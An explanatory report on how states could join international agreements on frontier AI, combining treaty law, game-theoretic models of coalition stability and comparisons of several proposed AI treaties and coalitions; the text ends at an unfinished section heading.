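# Opt-in accession to international agreements on frontier AI

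## What is an opt-in agreement, and what would one on frontier AI ask of states?

An opt-in agreement is one that some states or government agencies make among themselves and that others may choose to join later. Most multilateral treaties work this way to some degree. Several proposals for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would rely heavily on this approach. A few major states would write the rules and start following them, and other states would then decide whether to join. The states that write such an agreement are its founders, and a state that could join but stays outside is a holdout. The hard question for any opt-in agreement is how to get holdouts to join.

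### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Whether an agreement is a treaty depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* counts the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong as a treaty, but not the 1992 Rio Declaration.

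Once negotiators have settled the text, a state usually signs it. Signature alone rarely binds a state to a modern multilateral treaty. It shows that the government intends to ratify, and it obliges the state in the meantime not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state becomes bound by the treaty when it ratifies, and the time between signing and ratifying lets the government win approval at home and pass any laws it will need.

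Accession lets a state join a treaty it did not sign, perhaps because it missed the deadline or had no part in the talks. The state deposits a single document with the depositary (the government or organization that keeps the treaty's records) and from then on has the same standing as a state that ratified. It normally accepts the text as it stands, but it may be able to make a reservation, a declaration that it will not apply a particular provision. A reservation must not contradict the treaty's object and purpose, and some treaties forbid reservations.

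Consent does not take full effect until the treaty enters into force. Under rules called minimum participation clauses, most multilateral treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have consented, and some also require particular kinds of states to be among them. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, includes two clauses that set a share of trade instead of a number of states. The terms of the International Copper Study Group required states with at least 80% of the copper trade, and those of its jute counterpart required states with 60% of the jute trade.

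Governments can also join a non-binding framework without any of these steps. A minister or agency head announces that the country will take part, no parliament has to vote, and the other members have no legal claim if the country later does something else. "Accession" here includes joining such frameworks, but a state that joins one has promised less and can leave simply by no longer taking part. Non-binding texts sometimes become binding later. Parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, may now be binding as customary law, although its drafters in 1948 did not intend it to be binding.

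An early agreement on frontier AI could easily be non-binding. Maas and Villalobos noted in *International AI Institutions* (2023) that US policy was drifting from treaties toward non-binding agreements. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers diplomacy up to mid-2025, Natorski describes states negotiating mainly soft-law commitments, which carry political weight but no legal force.

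### Who may join

An open agreement admits any state that accepts its terms. Drafters who want universal membership often write "all States" into the text, as they did in the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. The phrase has caused trouble over who counts as a state. The UN Secretary-General, who is depositary of more than 500 treaties, does not accept instruments from Taiwan. Taiwan's exclusion would matter more for AI than for most subjects because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The founders could let Taiwan join by naming entities other than states in the text, as the drafters of the Law of the Sea Convention did, but if China were a founder, it would have to agree.

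A conditional agreement admits newcomers who meet a test or win the existing parties' approval. The 2003 agreement on railways in the Arab Mashreq is a strict example. Members of the UN's commission for Western Asia may join freely, but any other state needs the approval of every commission member that is already a party.

A closed agreement has no standing offer of membership to outsiders. A treaty that has no provision on accession is closed by default, because a new state can join only if the negotiating states agree. Founders who want other states to join later therefore have to include an accession clause.

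Opting in also differs from opting out. A state that does nothing stays free of the obligation under an opt-in rule but takes it on under an opt-out rule. The World Health Organization uses an opt-out rule for its International Health Regulations, where an amendment binds every member that does not reject it within a set period. There is no general power in international law to bind outsiders this way, so opt-out rules work only among states that have already joined an agreement or organization. A frontier-AI agreement might well have states join by accession and then use an opt-out procedure to update technical rules that would otherwise be out of date within months.

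### Where frontier AI comes from

A handful of companies build frontier AI, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China.

Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in its running series *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the older, often repeated shares of 75% and 15%. Those match Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, which measured clusters of chips and did not use customs records. China's share is less certain by any method. Epoch AI's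 median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025, and the high end of its range is more than five times the low end.

If an AI agreement adopted the copper group's rule, it would take effect once its members held 80% of the world's AI computing power. The United States and China, with about 82% between them, could bring it into force on their own. Any group that reached 80% would have to include the United States. It could leave out China if its other members held nearly half of the computing power outside those two countries.

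The gap between the two countries' models is narrower, and it changes. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Then, in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests and prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the renewed American lead at up to nine months, after the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies made their models harder to copy. On the composite index the article cites, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

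In October, however, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But that figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, and nobody can reliably convert such a difference into months. It also predates the newest American models.

The exact gap matters less for the makeup of a founding group than the absence of a third contender. Mistral, a French company, released a model in May 2025 that scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored about 147. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost about $20 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and argue that no mid-sized economy could keep up alone. But they think such countries could reach the frontier by pooling money, chips and researchers. If they are right, two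 founders who cover the frontier today might not cover it in a few years.

Two founders would also cover much less of the activity surrounding frontier development. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so any government or company with enough chips can run the models. Data centers elsewhere in Asia have rented computing power to Chinese developers. A small founding group is plausible because few states build frontier systems, but many more states could undermine the group's rules.

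### Three levels of obligation

The agreement's obligations matter as much as its membership. Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for AI institutions by function, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. For judging which states would join, sorting obligations by how much a government has to change at home is more useful. Three levels are enough: information, oversight and limits.

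At the information level, members agree to share information. For example, each state could be required to record every serious AI incident on its territory in a shared database, in an agreed format, within three days. Maas and Villalobos describe a 2023 proposal by Mulgan and others for a global AI observatory with a standardized database of this kind. A government could take on this duty without restricting what its companies build, although it would need some way to make them report incidents.

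At the oversight level, members supervise their developers in a common way. Each state might have to make its frontier developers submit every new model to a government testing body before release, and these bodies would all run the same tests and share the results. Parts of this already happen without an agreement. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute compared the same model's hacking skills with those of closed models and found a gap of four to seven months. Both bodies could do this because DeepSeek had published the weights. The institute also wanted to test Kimi K3, and was waiting for Moonshot to publish it. A foreign government can test a closed model, or any model before its release, only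 with the developer's consent or under a law in the developer's own country. The oversight level would oblige members to pass that law.

At the level of limits, members forbid something that their companies would otherwise do. A simple rule would bar any training run above a stated amount of computation unless the other members consent. Such a rule is hard to draft well. By Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, a ceiling of 10^26 operations would have stopped xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 but allowed OpenAI's GPT-5 a month later, even though GPT-5 scores higher on Epoch's index. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within three points of Grok 4 on that index with less than a hundredth of the computation. A fixed ceiling would therefore need frequent revision, which is one reason an opt-out procedure for technical updates looks attractive.

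A state need not accept every level at once. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols for different kinds of weapons. A state joins by accepting at least two of them and may add others at any time. Founders of an AI agreement could similarly put information, oversight and limits into separate protocols. More states would probably join, but many might accept only the information protocol.

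### Why competition law is the comparison

Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, forbids firms to fix prices with rivals or abuse a dominant position, and lets governments block mergers that would leave customers with too little choice. There is no world competition authority. Most national agencies claim power over conduct that affects their own market, wherever the firm has its headquarters, so a merger of two multinationals may need clearance from a dozen agencies, and a cartel may be fined on several continents. The agencies therefore often deal with the same firms, but under different statutes and with secrecy rules that limit what they can share. For decades they have tried to cooperate while keeping the power to decide their own cases, largely through voluntary bodies such as the International Competition Network (ICN), founded in 2001. The ICN's framework on fair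 procedure, the CAP, has been open to any willing agency since 2019. Governments that want to supervise frontier AI are in much the same situation, with a few firms selling everywhere and many national authorities of uneven strength. Some of the firms, including Google, are the same. The long history of cooperation among competition agencies shows which arrangements agencies joined and what limits they set on their cooperation.

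### What would count as success

People may mean different things when they call an opt-in agreement successful. The number of states that have joined is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to success for frontier AI. If every country except the United States and China acceded, the agreement would have some 190 members, which together would have about 18% of the world's AI computing power.

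A better test is whether the states that matter have joined, which is what breadth means here. Which states matter depends on the obligation. For limits on training, they are the United States, China and any country where a developer could rent enough chips to get around them. For incident warnings, far more states matter, because a model can do harm wherever people use it.

Neither test shows whether joining changes conduct. An agreement's depth is how far it requires members to do what they would not have done without it, and members can comply perfectly with an agreement that has no depth. A country with no frontier developer and few data centers gives up nothing today by accepting a ceiling on training runs, though its promise could bind it later. A country that already tests every model before release gives up little by promising to continue. Evidence that joining changes conduct has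 to come from states that changed a law or practice after joining and would not have done so otherwise.

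## When does a state gain by joining an agreement that others have started?

A state that stays outside an agreement may still enjoy much of its benefit. If a group of countries cuts its carbon emissions, the climate improves for every country, including those that cut nothing. Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can be kept from enjoying it, and they call a state a free rider when it enjoys the benefit without helping to provide it. Restraint in frontier AI would be partly a public good. If the leading developers held back a dangerous kind of system, people everywhere would be safer, whether or not their own governments had signed the agreement.

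Most of the theory about joining comes from economists who study environmental treaties. No outside authority can make a state join a treaty or stay in one, so these economists ask which agreements would be self-enforcing. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, use two tests. An agreement is profitable if every member does better than it would with no agreement. It is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Many agreements would be profitable but not stable.

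### Ten states and a shared danger

A small example with illustrative numbers shows why. It uses the linear model from *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998).

Suppose that ten identical states could each restrain their AI developers in some way. Each state that does so gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, but loses 3.5. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 2.5, so none does. If all ten acted, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, a net gain of 6.5.

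Now suppose some of them form an agreement and decide together whether to act. With three members, each would get 3 and give up 3.5, so they would not act. With four, each gets 4 and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. None of the four gains by leaving, because the other three would then lose by acting and would stop, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 0.5.

The fifth state has no such reason to join. If it joins, it gets 5 and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If it stays out, the four carry on without it, and it gets 4 and gives up nothing. So it stays out, as do the other five. The ten states together gain 26 out of a possible 65, and nearly all of that goes to the states that stay out.

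In Barrett's model, the stable group is always the smallest one for which acting is worthwhile. If the cost in the example rises to 8.5, nine states will hold together, but full cooperation is worth only 1.5 to each. If the cost falls to 1.5, full cooperation is worth 8.5 to each, but only two states will hold together. Large groups therefore form when there is little to gain from them. Barrett (1994) had already concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties can do little to improve on what states would do anyway when many states share the resource. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) similarly found in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* that stable coalitions exist but have few members.

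The same result holds when countries can choose how much to restrain themselves. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a version of Barrett's model in which ten identical countries also choose how much pollution to cut, and members cut more as their group grows. Three countries form a stable agreement, which raises the world's total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable group ranges from no countries to all ten, but large groups again appear only where cooperation adds little.

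These results rest on some strong assumptions, and three of them matter a good deal for AI.

One assumption in these models is that the states are identical. Real states differ, although Carraro and Siniscalco report that simulations with unequal countries largely confirmed the results. Because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, an agreement between the two alone could cover most of the computing power that a limit on training has to reach. In Barrett's model, two states facing a problem that only they can solve always manage to cooperate. The theory thus gives more reason to expect a founding deal between two countries than later accessions by others.

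The models also assume that each state can see what the others do. In the ten-state example, a founder that quits openly gets nothing, because the other three then stop complying. A founder that secretly lets its developers carry on gets 3 instead of the 0.5 it gets by complying, because the other three don't know and keep complying. Without verification, even the four founders would not keep to the agreement.

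Whether an agreement holds also depends on what the remaining members do when one leaves. In the basic model, they do whatever is best for them from then on. Some theorists assume instead that one departure ends the whole agreement. Under that rule, all ten states could stay in the agreement, since each would lose 6.5 by leaving. States that deal with each other year after year could make such a threat, but Barrett objects that they would not carry it out. If one of the ten left, the other nine could still net 5.5 each by continuing, so they would hurt themselves by stopping.

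### What would bring in the fifth state

The fifth state would be 2.5 worse off if it joined, because its own restraint has a cost of 3.5 and brings it a benefit of only 1. The founders could make up the difference with a membership benefit, *m*, which only members receive, a non-member penalty, *p*, which applies only to outsiders, or both. Joining then brings 1.5 + *m*, and staying out brings 4 − *p*. The fifth state joins once *m* + *p* reaches 2.5, and so does each state after it.

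A one-time payment to the newcomer is not enough. Suppose that the four founders pay the fifth state 2.5 between them. Each founder is left with 0.875, which is more than the 0.5 it had before. But four members are enough to sustain the agreement, so any founder can leave and collect 4 while the others carry on. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found that payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only if some states commit themselves to staying. Benefits and penalties that depend on continued membership avoid this problem, because a founder that leaves loses *m* and incurs *p* like any other member.

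So far, an outsider has only enjoyed the members' restraint. In AI it could also take advantage of it, for instance by winning the customers and researchers of companies that have slowed down. Let a holdout gain 0.5 from each restrained member by racing ahead. With *k* members already inside, staying out is worth an extra 0.5*k*, and the condition for joining becomes:

*m* + *p* ≥ 2.5 + 0.5*k*

| Members already inside | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, without racing | *m* + *p* needed without racing | *m* + *p* needed with racing |
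|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 7 |

The inducement needed to bring in the next state now grows as more states join, and it is largest for the last holdout. Even this is optimistic, because it counts what the racer gains but not what the members lose. If a member lost each 0.5 that the racer gained, four founders could not sustain the agreement. It would take six, and each later accession would require inducements of 7.

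States also differ in how much incentive they need to join. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a multilateral treaty wastes incentives by offering every state the same terms, however hard each finds it to comply. Separate deals avoid this waste, but someone has to negotiate each one.

### Tariffs as a membership fee

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested the idea using estimates for the real world economy. Club members keep their domestic carbon prices at or above an agreed target and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it does not depend on how much carbon went into a product. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and searched by computer for stable memberships under 44 combinations of target price and tariff.

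With no tariff, no region joined at any target carbon price. At targets of $12.50 and $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, every region joined when the tariff was 2% or more. At $50, two regions still stayed out with a 6% tariff. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and with mid-range tariffs so few joined that the global average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target. Across all combinations with a tariff, regions joined 68% of the time on average. The rate was 88% for Canada, 70% for the United States, 63% for China and 45% for South Africa, whose economy is especially carbon-intensive.

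Nordhaus's figures for the United States closely fit the ten-state example. With a $25 target and all the other high-income countries already in the club, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there is no tariff. With a 4% tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade (*p*), and joining brings it $36.7 billion (*m*), because it can then levy the tariff on the countries still outside. Together, *p* and *m* far exceed the $8.2 billion needed. The larger of the two, *m*, would shrink as more countries joined, because there would be fewer outsiders left to tax.

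Nordhaus's study depends heavily on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. He would have governments amend trade law to forbid retaliation, but he warns of the danger to the trading system and presents the study as an extended example, not a treaty proposal. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a treaty must enforce participation but doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. Carraro and Siniscalco note that some countries may lose by carrying out the sanctions they threaten. Nordhaus answers that a small tariff is profitable for the country that imposes it, so members have no reason to hold back. This argument is harder to apply to AI, where a likely penalty is refusing to sell chips, because the seller loses revenue by refusing. Founders might accept that loss for security reasons, in which case their security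 motive would make the threat credible.

### Does a broad agreement have to be shallow?

Nordhaus's club failed at $100 because the target raised the cost of joining but not the harm done by the tariffs. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), whose definition of depth is used here, found a similar problem among states already in an agreement in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to equal cuts. Each could gain for a while by cheating, and the other punishes cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent one cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the preferences and interest rate they chose, but under a range of plausible assumptions the temptation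 to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as cuts deepen.

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states nearly always comply with their treaties and that formal punishment is rare. These scholars attributed most lapses to vague wording, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and recommended help and discussion instead of sanctions. Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is high but reject the conclusion about sanctions. States choose which treaties to sign, and they may comply so well because they sign undemanding ones. For example, SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40% by 1985. The deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War are a difficulty for this argument,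 since those treaties provided for little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that a treaty's depth is judged against what states would have done without it, and that the Soviet system, which would have been the baseline, no longer existed.

Barrett's 1998 model settles part of this dispute because it assumes, as the optimists do, that members comply. Even if every member always keeps its word, the fifth state in the example stays out. Good compliance records are therefore poor evidence that a demanding agreement would attract new members.

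If deep commitments put states off, founders might do best to start with a few committed members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that this advice depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If eleven states choose one pollution limit by majority vote, the limit preferred by the sixth-keenest state wins. If only the five keenest belong, the third-keenest state's stricter limit wins, so admitting the reluctant states weakens the rule for everyone.

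Gilligan finds that the trade-off disappears when each state can have its own limit. In one of his examples, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the first four brings the world total down to about 3.5. If the fifth state joins and cuts its pollution only to 1.34, the others gain enough to accept stricter limits, and the total falls to about 2.2. But the fifth state would still be better off outside the four-state treaty. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. So he gives founders good reason to invite reluctant states on easier terms, but he does not show that those states would join an agreement that the founders had already started.

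Both cases could arise in AI. States could easily have different deadlines for setting up a testing body, or different amounts to spend on one. A cap on the size of training runs is harder to vary, because a higher cap would let a state build more powerful systems than its rivals, and few governments would sign a treaty that gave a rival that advantage. The trade-off probably remains for such a limit.

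Later studies do not support a simple rule. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions and that the supposed dilemma is probably misleading. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a group of states first negotiates a trade agreement, because large groups want more varied things. They expect no trade-off in follow-up agreements, such as those a regional bloc makes with outsiders. If they are right, the size of the founding group affects depth more than the number of states that join later does. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (2022), members cooperate only partially, and a small initial coalition can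 grow large over time. The choice is still between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones that do not.

### When each accession encourages the next

The incentives change if each member's contribution benefits only members, including itself. With the same ten states and numbers, the four founders still net 0.5 each, but the fifth state now gains 1.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it joins. The sixth gains 2.5 and the tenth 6.5. No state needs an inducement to join, and a state that stays out misses out on more as the group grows.

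Technical standards often work like this. A common testing standard for AI might too, if a developer that passed the test in one member country could sell in all of them. Each new member would then add a market. Gilligan mentions in passing that where such network effects exist, agreeing on a single policy may be the agreement's whole purpose, in which case requiring one does not drive members away.

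The agreement in the example is hard to start because everyone loses if it has three members or fewer, and a state that expects the others to stay out will stay out too. The tipping point is four members, after which each further state gains by joining.

Penalties can create a tipping point even when free riding is a problem. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 1 on each outsider, in the version where holdouts gain by racing. With four members, the total penalty on an outsider is 4, just below the 4.5 needed, so nobody joins. With five, it is 5, exactly the amount needed, and from then on the penalty grows faster than the gain from racing. One extra founder may therefore determine whether the agreement stays at four members or grows to all ten. The $100 carbon price did so badly in Nordhaus's model for the same reason. Few regions joined, so the tariff covered little of an outsider's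 trade, which gave the rest less reason to join.

A benefit that members share can also lose value as membership grows. Carraro and Siniscalco describe countries that cooperate on research and gain a competitive advantage from the resulting technology. The advantage shrinks as more competitors acquire the technology, and beyond some point the members may prefer to turn applicants away. Founders who offered access to advanced AI as a reward for joining could also be tempted to refuse applicants, especially if they valued their lead more than wide membership.

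### What minimum participation clauses can do

A minimum participation clause deals with the risk of going first. In the original example, where everyone benefits from restraint, fewer than four states would lose by restraining themselves without the rest. If the treaty takes effect only when four have ratified, each can ratify without risking that loss. If the clause also required both the United States and China to ratify, neither would be bound while the other remained free.

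A clause requiring a minimum number of ratifications is believable only if the states that have ratified would gain nothing by going ahead with one fewer than it requires. In this example, that means setting the minimum at four. If the treaty needed all ten ratifications and states believed the clause would be enforced, each would choose between 6.5 with the treaty and nothing without it, and all would ratify. But if nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine could get 5.5 each by waiving the clause and going ahead, and the holdout would get 9. A government that expects the others to do this will refuse to ratify.

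Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum participation clauses require. He takes this as a sign that such a clause usually helps states coordinate and does not deter free riders. In an opt-in agreement, the clause may therefore help bring the founders together, but once it is met, it gives later states no further reason to join.

### When a single holdout is enough

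In the ten-state example, restraint by nine states achieves 90% of what restraint by all ten would. Climate change is broadly similar, because a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm wherever it comes from, and cutting most emissions avoids much of the damage. Disease eradication is different, because as long as a virus circulates in one country, the others have to keep vaccinating. A ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model would be like eradication, because anyone can copy the weights once one company has published them.

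Suppose the ten states get 10 each if all of them act, and nothing if even one does not. No state can then gain by free riding. The tenth state gets 6.5 if it joins and nothing if it doesn't, so it joins without any inducement. If states are all alike, this kind of problem is easier than the original one.

But a state whose government thinks the danger is exaggerated might value the result at 3 instead of 10. It would lose 0.5 by joining, so it refuses, and its refusal leaves each of the other nine 6.5 worse off. A payment of 0.5 would change its mind, but the nine would together be willing to pay up to 58.5, and a holdout that knows this can ask for much more than 0.5. Even a government that wanted the agreement might pretend to be reluctant in order to be paid.

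Trust matters more here as well. If each of the other nine states has an independent 10% chance of breaking its word, the chance that all nine keep their word is only about 39%. The expected benefit is then 3.9, barely above the cost of 3.5. If each state's chance of breaking its word is 15%, the expected benefit falls to about 2.3, and a careful government should stay out even though it wants the agreement to succeed.

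Some dangers fall between these two cases. Nordhaus briefly considers a climate threshold beyond which damage would be unlimited, although his model does not include one. Many combinations of national emissions cuts could keep the world below it. He suggests that such an arrangement might survive one country leaving, but not several countries entering and leaving.

For frontier AI, the answer depends on what the agreement requires. An incident database is useful even if some countries do not contribute. A limit on training meant to prevent a catastrophe fails if one capable state ignores it, but few states today have enough chips to break such a limit. That number could grow quickly as developers learn to match earlier models with far less computation, and the founders would then need more states to join.

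## How would the proposed frontier-AI agreements bring in later members?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States halted frontier AI development on its own, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer in line would probably catch up in a couple of years. Even an agreement between the two leaders would therefore eventually depend on other states. Most people who draft such agreements accept this, but they have written far more about the founders' obligations to each other than about how other states would join.

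### A treaty run by two founders

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer and move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the treaty would apply to universities and ordinary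 companies in countries that have never had a frontier developer.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Each could veto any decision of the treaty's technical body. Together they could amend the whole treaty and ignore any amendment that other members recommended. Both would have to approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Each founder could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, a power no later member would have. The two founders would still watch each other through their own intelligence services.

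Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by these two countries to attract nearly all the others. The council's members would pay the regular budget, so members outside the council would owe no dues. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and outsiders might also face economic sanctions. If credible evidence showed that any country, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

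The draft has an article on withdrawal but none on accession, so it would be closed to later members by default, even though its drafters hope for worldwide membership. The deadlines would also need revising. Members must declare their chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, so a state that joined in the third year would immediately be in breach.

Scher and colleagues propose a way to include Taiwan, whose membership China would resist. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could accept AI inspectors in the same way without anyone having to recognize it as a state.

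They also sketch a gradual route, as a scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would first exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, and other countries could then volunteer reports in the same format. Limits on training would come later, so a hesitant government could start by sharing reports long before it had to decide whether to accept the limits.

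### Admission by an inspector's finding

Other proposals would have a technical body decide who qualifies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and others, 2023) proposed a new international organization that would certify whole countries if their oversight of AI met international standards. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a country would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries to earn a certificate, so the penalty for staying out would grow with each new member.

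*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips to reward countries that meet safeguards for frontier AI. An International AI Agency would set the safeguards and monitor compliance. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the safeguards. This restriction is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members may export nuclear material only to states that comply with IAEA safeguards. A country that fell short could change its rules and ask for a new assessment.

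This plan needs few founders, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the bottlenecks in chip production. It would not affect most of the chip trade, since it covers only about one chip in 400,000. Belfield would start with a registry of those chips, then add audits and security features built into the hardware, and only then refuse sales to countries outside the agency. He thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's anger at existing export controls and Western fears of espionage.

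Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty but set no terms for joining it later. Public AI safety institutes would examine models during development if they exceeded a threshold of computing power. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government responsible would have to make the developer pause. Scholefield and colleagues insist that the United States and China be members, and they consider shared benefits and trade the most promising incentives for signing.

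That gap is a problem because the institutes would hold most of the power, and many countries don't have one. Even a country with an institute might get close access only to models built on its own territory and have to trust foreign institutes' verdicts on the rest. Scholefield and colleagues mention other researchers' proposal for regional institutes to serve states that cannot staff their own. An accession clause could give each new member a share in a regional institute.

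### A coalition that starts without China

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, called on democracies to form a coalition on AI. Like-minded democracies would join first, followed by less aligned countries that were prepared to meet the coalition's standards. Members would coordinate their rules on dangerous AI, including mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another against AI attacks and could harmonize their approval of new medicines.

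Those standards go well beyond AI safety. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. A one-party state would have to change how it governs its people as well as how it supervises its developers. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join, but China's present government almost certainly would not join on these terms. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially if they had fewer chips, so the argument deserves close examination, though this interest does not refute it.

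Three months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then global coordination. Countries outside the democratic group would join only at the third step. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that, until then, he wants governments to withhold advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

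Under this plan, withholding chips is meant both to penalize countries that stay outside and to preserve the American lead. Amodei acknowledges that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down. The two aims would conflict if China asked to join. Founders who wanted only to get China to accept safety rules would sell it chips once it complied, but those who wanted to keep their lead would have a reason to find it non-compliant.

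Middle powers might prefer to start their own project, such as the joint frontier project that Abecassis and colleagues propose. That project would build AI, so it has little in common with a ceiling on training. If it worked, its members would need American and Chinese models less and could bargain harder over the terms of any oversight agreement. Belfield also considers a joint project, but his would be led by the United States and would again use access to chips to attract allies.

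The table compares the agreements on oversight and restraint.

| Proposal | Founders | Main duty | Who may join later | What joiners get | What holdouts face | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Halt progress toward superintelligence | All states in principle; no accession article | Supervised chips, security, no dues | No chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | The two founders, each with a veto |
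| Trager and others | No fixed group | Meet international oversight standards | Countries that earn a certificate | Trade in AI products with members | Limits on that trade | A certifying organization |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Must include the United States and China | Pause models that fail an audit | No terms set | Perhaps shared benefits and trade | No terms set | AI safety institutes |
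| Belfield | Chip-producing states | Regulate frontier AI and track chips | Countries that meet the agency's safeguards | The most advanced chips | No large purchases of those chips | An international AI agency helps monitor compliance |
| Amodei (June 2026) | Democracies | Common safety rules, chip controls, civil liberties | Countries that meet the coalition's standards | Chips, defense, economic benefits | No chips or chipmaking equipment | Sovereign states in coordination |

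### Which inducements could founders deliver?

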